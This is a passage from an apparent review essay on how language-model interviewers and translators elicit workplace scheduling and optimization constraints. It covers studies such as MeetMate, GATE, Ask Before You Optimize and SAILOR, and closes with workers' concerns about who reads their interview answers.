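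Both failures involved rules stated in the description. One problem required at least half of the employees to have weekends off, but SMILO counted employees whose shifts started on Saturday or Sunday instead of those who were off. In the other problem, it miscalculated weekend bonuses and dropped a rule that all 25 employees must be assigned to a shift. Adding examples to the prompt didn't restore the dropped rule.

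SMILO has no step for asking questions, so it can't reveal a rule that the description leaves out. It would also have trouble with the night dock, because its variables give the number of people on each shift but don't identify them. Someone would first have to add individual workers and their start dates to the graph.

### Scheduling meetings by conversation

An earlier project combined translation with conversation. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) began by asking 64 office workers at a technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled for a week. The participants tried the times a calendar tool suggested and recorded what was wrong with them and what information the calendar lacked, such as a colleague's real working hours or the need to collect a child from school. The researchers concluded that calendars rarely reflect everything that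 matters to their users.

MeetMate is a chat program that suggests a meeting time and lets the user object. If a user writes "I have to meet before 11am", a language model turns this into a short piece of code that accepts or rejects each possible time, and places the code in a list of constraints ordered by priority. The program then scores all the times and suggests a new one. Before writing any code, the language model checks whether the program has the data it needs. It should refuse a request for a conference room, for instance, because the program has no access to room bookings.

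When the researchers tested these steps on preferences from the diaries, the code was more reliable than the check for missing data. With GPT-4, about 95% of the time slots the code accepted satisfied the preference, and the code accepted about 94% of the slots that it should have. The check was right only about 80% of the time. In a task allocator, a mistake in this check could lead to a rule about new hires when the system doesn't know who they are. Both tests covered only preferences that people had already stated.

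MeetMate helps discover users' preferences mainly by giving them a concrete suggestion to react to, as a shadow run does for workers. Someone might realize that she wants a break only after seeing two hours of back-to-back meetings. Lawless and colleagues observed this kind of change in a study in which ten people scheduled meetings at an invented company.

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested the value of such conversations on a larger scale. They generated nearly 3,500 conversations about start times for ten San Francisco schools, with language models playing principals, parents and other interested people. Each simulated person had a hidden formula for scoring schedules. Conversations led to the best possible schedule 65% of the time. A single exchange did so 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to mention everything at the start.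 Real principals may have less stable preferences and less patience.

### Tests of asking about what is missing

The idea of having a language model lead the questioning goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called GATE. In GATE, GPT-4 interviews a person for five minutes and then predicts that person's decisions. The 388 participants answered questions about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. In six of ten comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than descriptions that participants wrote themselves.

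The email task shows that people's written rules can exclude cases they would accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. A dispatcher who says that new hires never work the dock alone might likewise accept a plan that breaks her rule, so it makes sense for an AI interviewer to test rules on examples.

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, adapted GATE and other methods to optimization. They took 100 complete problems and removed 178 facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions, such as whether a delivery route has to return to its starting point. A language model could question a simulated user, who had the missing facts but never volunteered them. The language model succeeded if it asked about all the important ones before declaring itself ready to build the optimization model.

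Without a special method, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 58% of runs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, GATE raised the success rate from 47% to 56%. The researchers' own method keeps a list of unresolved gaps and bases its questions on them. With multiple-choice questions, it reached 68%, but it asked roughly ten questions per problem instead of two or three. Over five runs, it recovered 617 of 890 missing facts (69%), compared with 52% for ordinary multiple-choice questioning.

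That 69% is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring $R$ for a language model, but it is probably higher than a workplace would yield. The researchers removed facts that somebody had already written down, and the simulated user could always supply them. Any modeller would also know to ask about many of these facts, such as whether routes return to the depot. A language model can learn to ask that from textbooks, but they won't teach it to ask about a market that blocks a loading bay on Thursdays.

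The researchers' method also stopped asking questions too early in 41% of runs when the questions were open-ended. A company could reduce this risk by setting a minimum list of topics to cover and always asking workers to describe a day when the plan failed.

### AI interviewers and real workers

Researchers have started using AI interviewers with employees, but none of the studies here counts how many scheduling constraints real workers revealed. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an interviewer that adjusts its questions to the employee's expertise and checks that it isn't repeating itself. Its case study was about employees' use of language models, and its evaluation covered the quality of the questions and the interview. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), on software requirements interviews,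 reports that language models left to chat freely tend to ask generic questions early on and often fail to bring out implicit requirements.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested an AI agent that gathered descriptions of datasets from simulated employees. Across 864 simulations of invented companies, the agent recovered 94.9% of the knowledge it was looking for. It could often piece the answer together from colleagues without reaching the only specialist, which supports interviewing people in several jobs. But simulated employees don't leave things out because they seem obvious, or keep quiet to protect a quota, as real workers might.

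Some evidence from real people suggests that even a good interview misses part of what experts know. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert maths tutors responded to the same pupils' mistakes, and had it write guidance based on the difference. Novices who read this guidance wrote better replies than novices who read guidance from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the researchers compared its scores with those of experienced tutors.

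Tutoring differs greatly from scheduling, but the method of Bouscary and colleagues similarly infers rules from the changes people make to plans. An AI interviewer could ask dispatchers about each inferred rule, so it would have questions specific to their workplace that a textbook couldn't provide.

### Plausible guesses and easy agreement

A language model that lacks a fact can fill the gap with a plausible guess. If the supervisor never says how long someone counts as new, the model might choose 90 days, and the finished code will run just as well as if she had given that number. Ge and colleagues found that language models without a special method made between 0.4 and 0.7 of these unstated assumptions per run, on problems with fewer than two missing facts on average.

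*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in a language model's code with those in the user's description and asks the user about any that the model made up. On seven sets of problems with missing numbers, the code found the correct optimal value for 6–34% of problems without these questions and 27–88% with them. The simulated user always gave the exact number, but a real supervisor might say "a couple of months".

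This check would flag the 90 days, but it would miss that the language model had let two new hires work together, because that mistake doesn't involve a number. Sadeghi and colleagues found that questions about numbers couldn't repair a model with the wrong structure. On their most complex set of problems, the program found the correct value for only 46%, even when the description was complete.

Another safeguard is to have the user approve a summary. The interviewer in *ORPilot* (2026), a tool for business users, asks at most one question at a time and ends by summarizing the objective, variables and constraints. The supervisor might notice "90 days" in such a summary, but she is less likely to notice what it leaves out. A fluent summary is also easy to approve without much thought.

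It is hard to tell how often people approve a summary without checking it closely. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals reviewed a language model's summary of what they knew and made few changes. The summaries may have been accurate, or the participants may not have checked them closely. To find out, a company could insert a false rule into some summaries, count how many people object, and correct the rule afterwards. It could also replace part of the summary with examples. A supervisor who would approve "new hires must not work alone" might object to a roster that puts two new hires on the dock together.

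### Who reads the answers

Workers may tell an AI interviewer less if they don't know where their answers will go. In the same experiment, Song and colleagues asked participants whether an imaginary employer could reuse their knowledge. Thirty of 31 (97%) agreed when other professionals would use it, compared with 23 of 30 (77%) when AI systems would. Those in the AI group worried about losing control and being replaced. The participants worked in management, sales, marketing and human resources.

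In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 US workers and told half of them that employers can use records of their work to train AI. The workers who were told this said they were more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to avoid documenting what they do. The survey measured only stated intentions. A rule about the night dock wouldn't allow software to replace anyone who works there, but a recorded interview contains more than the rule and might reveal a time-saving shortcut that a housekeeper would rather keep private.

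Cullen and colleagues also use a theoretical model to argue that letting each worker sell their own data can leave workers as a group worse off, because what one person reveals weakens everyone else's bargaining position. Similarly, a company that learns one housekeeper's shortcut could raise the room quota for all of them. An agreement covering the whole workforce would therefore protect workers better than individual consent forms. It could specify who may read the transcripts, forbid using them to set quotas, and require the company to delete them once workers have approved the constraints.

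A field experiment at a large consulting firm, due to run until July 2027, may provide better evidence on what makes people share what they know. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* explains that employees there can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and that a randomly chosen half receive credit for doing so, including promotion opportunities.
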